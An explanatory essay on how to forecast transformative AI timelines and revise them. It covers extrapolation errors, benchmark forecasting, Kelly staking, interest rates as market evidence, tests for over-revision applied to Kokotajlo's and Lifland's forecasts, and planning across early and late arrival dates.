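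Extrapolation fails when the pace changes or when the forecaster measures the pace on the wrong thing. Many forecasters extended earlier growth rates in revenue, and their predictions were much too low. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's 2020 report, which compared AI training with biology. According to the review, Cotra was close on how fast hardware would become cheaper and how much companies would spend, but she assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies the value of a given amount of computing power by 3.7 and the second by 243. Her estimate came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which most of the easy improvements had already been made.

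Expert judgement has the better record where no trend exists, at least in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where AI surprised subject experts less than it surprised superforecasters. Even the experts usually predicted slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, people who followed AI closely showed no consistent bias on benchmarks, although the tests were new and had only short records of scores.

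How accurately someone forecasts benchmark scores is very little help in judging their date for transformative AI. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and people who expected it later averaged 0.059, while individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The two groups could score alike because, as Epoch AI explains, people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, mostly for this reason. Erdil can expect the same scores as Lifland next year and still give only a 30% chance that AI will do all remote work within ten years.

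*2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast by Barnett, who doesn't expect economic growth above 15% in any year up to 2029 but does expect *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until then. If he is right, several more years of accurate benchmark forecasts will not show whose date for transformative AI is better. Revenue and measured research speed-up are more relevant to that dispute, and forecasters have so far underestimated both, but the answer still depends on how long the growth lasts. The three companies' revenue would have to grow a thousandfold to equal today's US economy, which would take 4.4 years at the pace of 2025 and 6.3 years if it tripled annually. No record of one-year forecasts tests whether either pace can continue for that long.

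## How to hold and revise a position when the date is uncertain

Nobody can yet show whose date for transformative AI is right, but people still have to choose careers, investments and safety measures that depend on when it arrives. They can choose well with a vague forecast if they limit what they would lose by getting the date wrong. They also need to revise the forecast by about as much as new evidence justifies.

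### Right about the technology, ruined by the date

In *Timing Technology*, Gwern argues that foresight about technology is nearly useless to the person who has it. Visionaries were often right about what would come, but a company has to launch at the right moment, and forecasts of that moment are typically off by years. One observer expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until they suddenly took off.

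Investing in a whole field does not easily solve the problem. In 1909 there were 272 car companies. Three came to lead the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt. Sometimes the winner is still private while it beats its rivals, as Facebook was, so the public cannot buy its shares until its success is widely known.

Researchers are also poor guides to whether their field is ready, since few of them would recommend stopping their own work for twenty years. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported that most of his colleagues expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years and mostly agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle. Gwern thinks the computers of the time were too weak by a factor of at least a million. Their range of dates may still turn out to be right, although they were wrong about hardware.

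Gwern proposes spreading attempts widely and returning to old failures. He compares this to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Each option is picked with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that it is the best.

Suppose a funder can always back a project of a familiar kind, which succeeds 10% of the time, or try an idea whose success rate is unknown. If the funder at first considers every success rate equally likely, then after n failures in a row, the chance that the idea's success rate is above 10% is 0.9^(n+1). Under Thompson sampling, the funder tries the idea again with that probability.

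| Failures so far | Probability of trying the idea again |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 40 | 1% |

The probability never reaches zero, and old failures should count for less when conditions have changed. Early virtual reality failed largely because sensors and displays were too expensive. If the funder gives 20 old failures half their weight because parts are now cheaper, the probability of another attempt rises from 11% to 31%.

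This is good advice for a funder with many projects, but a founder may have only a few attempts and can lose everything on one. Gwern accepts that society benefits from attempts that are bad bets for the people who make them. His evidence is a collection of striking cases, which doesn't show how many attempts would be enough or how often to return to a failed idea.

### When being late costs more

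Mistiming a safeguard can be much worse than mistiming a company. If a company fails, another can follow it, but a safeguard that arrives after the AI it was meant to control may be useless.

Suppose we lose E for each year a safeguard is ready too early and L for each year it is late. The expected loss is smallest if the safeguard is ready when the probability that the AI has arrived reaches E/(E + L). A slight delay saves at the yearly rate E if the AI has not arrived and adds losses at the rate L if it has, and at that date the expected savings and added losses are equal.

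Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance that it would by 2047. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks being a year late is as bad as being a year early should plan for 2047. If being a year late is nine times as bad, they should plan for 2027. People who agree on the timeline can therefore reasonably plan for dates twenty years apart.

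Starting early is also risky, because developers might abandon the kind of AI a safeguard was designed for, and much of the work would then have to start again. Michie thought Charles Babbage had wasted his time and money on mechanical computers, because the technology of his day could not support them. But he also suggested treating such projects as prototypes, which show that something is possible and what is holding it back. A cheap prototype is a sensible compromise when early work might be wasted but a late start would be dangerous.

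### How much to stake

Even a bet at good odds can ruin someone who stakes too much. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money people should stake if they want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. If p is the probability of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked, the share is

f = p − (1 − p)/b

This value of f maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which is p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f) for someone who starts with one dollar.

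The fast-growth side in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gets odds of 4:1, so b is 4. Someone who gives that side a 35% chance should stake 0.35 − 0.65/4, or about 19%, of their money. The next table shows how fast money would typically grow over many bets at these odds.

| Share staked | Growth per bet if the true chance is 35% | Growth per bet if the true chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
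| 19% | 6.3% | −1.6% |
| 37.5% | 1.5% | −11.6% |
| 50% | −6.4% | −21.7% |

Suppose someone stakes the full Kelly share, 19% of their money, because they think the chance is 35%. If the chance is really 25%, they will slowly lose money, even though the bet is still favourable. Staking half the Kelly share gives up about a fifth of the growth but leaves room for that mistake. This caution makes sense for AI dates, where an error of ten points is easy to make.

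The formula also assumes that the bettor's other wealth doesn't depend on the result. If explosive growth would double that wealth, the best stake falls to 0.35 − 2 × 0.65/4, or 2.5%, because the bet would pay only when the bettor was already richer.

Bets on a single trend should count as one bet. Suppose someone stakes about 19% of their money at these odds on each of five benchmarks that will all rise or stall together. They have staked about 94% of their money on one event that has a 65% chance of not happening. They should divide the 19% among the five bets. Someone who works for an AI company, owns its shares and has moved to an expensive city to be near it has also made several bets that should count as one.

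### Surviving until the forecast pays

An investor with a correct position can also be forced to give it up before it pays off. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out that professional investors mostly manage other people's money, and that their clients judge them by recent results. If a fund bets against a wrong price and the price gets worse, the fund loses money and its clients withdraw. It then has to close the bet just when the bet has become most attractive. Funds that foresee this bet less, so the price can stay wrong for a long time.

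Borrowing has the same effect. An investor with $100 borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares in an AI company. The shares fall by 40%, to $120, and the lender forces a sale. After repaying the loan, the investor has $20, a loss of 80%. If the shares then triple, as the investor expected, the holding would have been worth $360, or $260 after repaying the loan.

Bettors can avoid depending on a single date by splitting their money across several deadlines. In this invented example, someone with $1,200 can bet it all on AI reaching some milestone by the end of 2030, or bet $300 on each of four deadlines. The market probabilities are 10% by the end of 2028, 20% by 2030, 30% by 2032 and 40% by 2034, and the odds offered match them.

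| Milestone reached | One bet on 2030 | Ladder of four bets |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | +$4,800 | +$5,050 |
| 2029 or 2030 | +$4,800 | +$2,050 |
| 2031 or 2032 | −$1,200 | +$550 |
| 2033 or 2034 | −$1,200 | −$450 |
| Later or never | −$1,200 | −$1,200 |

The ladder pays less if the milestone arrives in 2029 or 2030, but it still makes a profit if the forecast is off by a year or two. The first deadline also gives the bettor some feedback after two years. But the ladder does not protect against being wrong about the technology, since all four bets lose if the milestone never comes.

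### Low interest rates as evidence against short timelines

Investors have far more at stake than individual bettors, so their expectations might be informative. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

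The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures impatience and rises with the risk of death, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, close to the level in rich countries in 2023, while growth of 30% a year would give 31%.

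In an earlier forum post from January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a group did not have short median timelines, but they are compatible with a small chance of early arrival. Suppose there is a constant yearly probability, or hazard rate, of an event that makes money worthless to bondholders because they are either dead or extremely rich. That probability adds roughly the same number of points to the interest rate. A forecaster with a median wait of 8 years has a hazard rate of 8.7% a year, so if investors agreed, real rates would be near 11% instead of 2%. A median of 28 years would still add 2.5 points. But a 10% chance within 30 years would add only about 0.35 points,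 a difference that ordinary economic news could easily hide.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using yields on inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries showed a similar link. But the American bond data begin only in 1999, and periods of 10 or 20 years overlap heavily, so there are few independent observations. None of these economies has grown at close to 30% a year.

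The theory has exceptions, and Chow and colleagues discuss some of them. Greater uncertainty about future income makes people save more, which lowers rates. New products could keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. So could a strong desire to be richer than others, because rapid growth for everyone would leave people as eager for money as before.

A more practical objection is that investors with short timelines cannot gain much by correcting the market. If they are right, their winnings arrive when money no longer matters to them. They could profit sooner if other investors came to agree with them, but they would have to predict when that will happen and survive losses until then, which is the problem Shleifer and Vishny described. They could instead spend more and save less, but a few people doing this would hardly move interest rates.

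The latest evidence is harder to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examine US government bond yields around 30 dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. In the July 2026 version, they find that long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if the releases made investors expect transformative AI sooner.

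Andrews and Farboodi used the Metaculus forecast for general AI to separate good news about progress from bad. Yields fell mainly around the releases that brought the forecast date forward. The pattern held when they removed any one, two or three releases. If the simple theory is right, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty such reductions would lower that probability by 3 points, which is hard to believe unless other news kept raising it.

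Another explanation is that the gains from AI may go to people who already own shares, while buyers of safe bonds expect to become poorer. Rich people may also save much of their gains, partly in bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and, if markets fully accounted for it, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. As one reader objected, nobody knows how much of this markets have already taken into account.

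*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which Andrews and Farboodi cite, builds on the same method. It found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study that infers high but very uncertain expected growth from technology companies' huge capital spending.

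These results suggest that investors pay attention to AI progress, but they don't show what date investors expect. They also weaken the original argument, because if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields are weaker evidence that investors expect little from AI.

How much low interest rates should reduce a forecaster's confidence in short timelines depends on how likely investors would be to notice that transformative AI was close. Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 35% chance, and thinks rates would be high with 50% probability if short timelines are correct and 5% otherwise. Seeing low rates should then reduce the 35% to 22%. If the forecaster thinks investors would be less likely to notice, and so replaces the 50% with 10%, the 35% should fall only to 34%.

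### When a moving date is a mistake

Under a constant hazard rate, a forecaster's median moves a year later with every year that passes without the event, even if the forecaster has made no error. It moves faster if the forecaster is unsure of the rate. Someone who in early 2022 gave equal weight to median waits of 8 and 28 years had a combined median of early 2036. If nothing has happened by early 2027, the slower rate has become more likely and the median is autumn 2042, more than six and a half years later than it was five years before.

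A forecast based on a trend implies what measurements should show at each date, so a missed date is evidence about the trend. METR's doubling time of 89 days puts AI's 50% time horizon at a month of work by January 2027. Suppose tests in June 2027 give a horizon of 40 hours, up from 12 hours sixteen months earlier. A forecaster could keep the old doubling time and move the date to the end of 2027. But the horizon would have doubled about every 280 days, and at that pace it would reach a month in early 2029. The forecaster should therefore revise the trend as well as the date.

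Forecasters can also revise too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for this. It relies on the fact that a rational person who expected to raise or lower a probability p later would do so now. For such a person, the expected square of each change therefore equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of their uncertainty.

At a probability of 20%, this measure of uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and it falls to zero when the answer is known. The squared changes in the forecast should therefore add up to 0.16 on average by the time the question is settled, and to no more than that before. A rise from 20% to 40% has a squared change of 0.04, and so does the fall back to 20%. Rising and falling like this twice brings the total to 0.16 but leaves the forecaster as uncertain as at the start.

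A rational person can revise more than the average by chance. Up to one in five rational people could reach five times the average, which would take ten of these swings. The test is therefore much better at detecting excessive revision across many people or questions than in one person's forecast.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published updates to their median forecasts of when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Most of the dates in the table come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The dates in the last row come from subtracting "about 1.5 years", which is how far AI Futures Project said both medians had moved in April 2026.

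The test requires the probability of a fixed event, which a median alone doesn't give. The columns for arrival by the end of 2030 therefore assume a constant hazard rate from the date of each forecast.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | By end of 2030 | Lifland's median | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 81% | 2032 | 43% |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 71% | 2031 | 47% |
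| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 57% | 2033 | 38% |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 54% | 2035 | 31% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 50% | January 2035 | 32% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 64% | Mid-2033 | 37% |

Kokotajlo's squared changes add up to about 0.05, well below the 0.15 that a starting probability of 81% allows. But his uncertainty rose as his probability moved from 81% to 64%, closer to even odds, whereas a rational forecaster's uncertainty should fall on average. Lifland's squared changes add up to 0.017 and his uncertainty fell by 0.012. These are almost equal, as they should be on average for a rational forecaster. If the two forecasters' real distributions were narrower than those assumed in the table, the same changes in median would mean larger changes in probability.

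If a forecaster's uncertainty rises over one series of updates, that is weak evidence of a mistake. In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that uncertainty should fall on average, but could easily rise if timelines lengthen, because the probability then spreads over more years. Kokotajlo's timeline lengthened and his uncertainty rose in this way during 2025.

His median also moved later at every change between January 2025 and January 2026. A run like this can mean that someone is reacting too slowly to the evidence, but part of the shift comes from time passing without the event, and four changes are too few to establish a habit. His median moved much further in 2020, from about 2050 early in the year to 2030 in November, although the first figure is a rough reconstruction and the second referred to a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

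The reasons for the changes matter more than their size. In early 2025, Kokotajlo was persuaded by an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and suspected that a slowdown in pre-training had shaped his intuitions. In April 2026, he and Lifland responded to faster growth in time horizons and to the popularity of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. These changes were reactions to events in the world, whereas Lifland's move to 2033 in July 2025 came partly from correcting errors in the group's model, so readers could learn little about AI from it.

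Lifland moved his forecast from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and says he forgets exactly why. He thinks his next move, to 2035, came at least partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Other people's opinions can be good evidence, but someone who adopts them without noticing may later count them as independent support for the same view.

Comparing forecasts from different dates is easy to get wrong. Several newspapers compared 2027, the single most likely year in the April 2025 forecast, with the date the new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. These are different statistics, so the gap between them doesn't show how far the forecast moved. AI Futures Project also acknowledges that it didn't make clear whether its forecasts before August 2026 assumed the fastest technically feasible progress, as the later ones do. The group's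 November announcement that AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027 concerned an earlier milestone than the one in the table. Even if the announcement raised Kokotajlo's probability for the later milestone to 85%, the squared changes in his probability would add up to only about 0.10.

### Separate beliefs about the method and the date

Forecasters can estimate the probability that the present method is enough to produce transformative AI, and separately estimate when it will arrive if the method is enough. Then, if a predicted date passes, they can avoid both writing off the technology and pushing the date back forever.

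Suppose someone thinks the present method has a 60% chance of being enough. They put the chance of arrival by 2031 at 25% if it is enough and 1% if it isn't. If 2031 passes without arrival, their confidence in the method should fall only from 60% to 53%, because an early arrival was never very likely. Now suppose that scores on most tests stop rising for two years although developers keep adding compute, and that this is five times as likely if the method is not enough. That observation alone would reduce the 60% to 23%. People who dismissed virtual reality after early failures mistook evidence about the price of parts for evidence about the idea.

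### Triggers written in advance

It is easier to decide what an observation should mean before seeing it. A useful trigger consists of a measurement, a date, and the change in belief or plans that will follow. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 35% chance of arriving by 2035 might consider whether the agents' success rate will reach 80% by the end of 2027, and judge this 70% likely if such AI is coming by 2035 and 30% likely if it isn't.

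| Result at the end of 2027 | Chance of this result | New probability of arrival by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% reached | 44% | 56% |
| 80% not reached | 56% | 19% |

The two new probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, average 35%, the same as the starting belief. If they didn't, one of the numbers would be wrong. The table also prevents the forecaster from treating a success as important but ignoring a failure.

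Triggers have to leave enough time to act. Confirming a change in trend can take a year, and a response such as training staff or building a secure data centre might take two more. On a trend with a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon grows about 330-fold in those three years. Someone who needs to be ready when AI can do a month of work would therefore have to act when it can do half an hour, a level that models passed by the end of 2024. Slow preparations have to begin before there is a clear signal, while the probability is still modest.

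### Plans for early and late dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people's timelines are too narrow. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, he recommends a distribution spread over several decades, for two reasons. First, well-informed people from different fields disagree so much that nobody should be confident their own group is right. Second, many of the people known for short timelines, including Kokotajlo, have broad distributions themselves.

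The first reason is strong if the experts have different evidence and comparable judgement, but weaker if some have thought about the question for years and others for ten minutes in a survey. Still, no track record shows whose long-range forecasts to trust, so there is little basis for giving any one group most of the weight.

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him, and he doesn't rule out arrival within nine months. He wants people to hedge against early arrival now while preparing for a later date, when the world may be very different. A plan that works acceptably in both cases is attractive but isn't always the best choice. The example below gives invented scores for how much good each of three plans would do.

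| Plan | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Work only on urgent safeguards | 60 | 20 |
| Spend ten years building expertise | 5 | 80 |
| Divide the effort | 40 | 50 |

Dividing the effort minimises the largest possible regret. Its score is never more than 30 points below the best plan's, while each of the other plans can fall short by 55 or more. But if early arrival has a 30% chance, building expertise has an expected score of 57.5 and dividing the effort only 47. Dividing the effort has the highest expected score only when the chance of early arrival is between 46% and 60%. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than to maximise impact as a common mistake.

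The compromise appeals more to people who don't trust their probabilities or would find it hard to change plans later. Kokotajlo's implied chance of arrival by the end of 2030, for instance, moved between 50% and 81% within sixteen months, enough to change which plan scores best. The compromise also appeals more to someone acting alone, such as a small country with one safety institute. A large organisation can have some people work on urgent safeguards while others build expertise, and move staff between them as the evidence changes.
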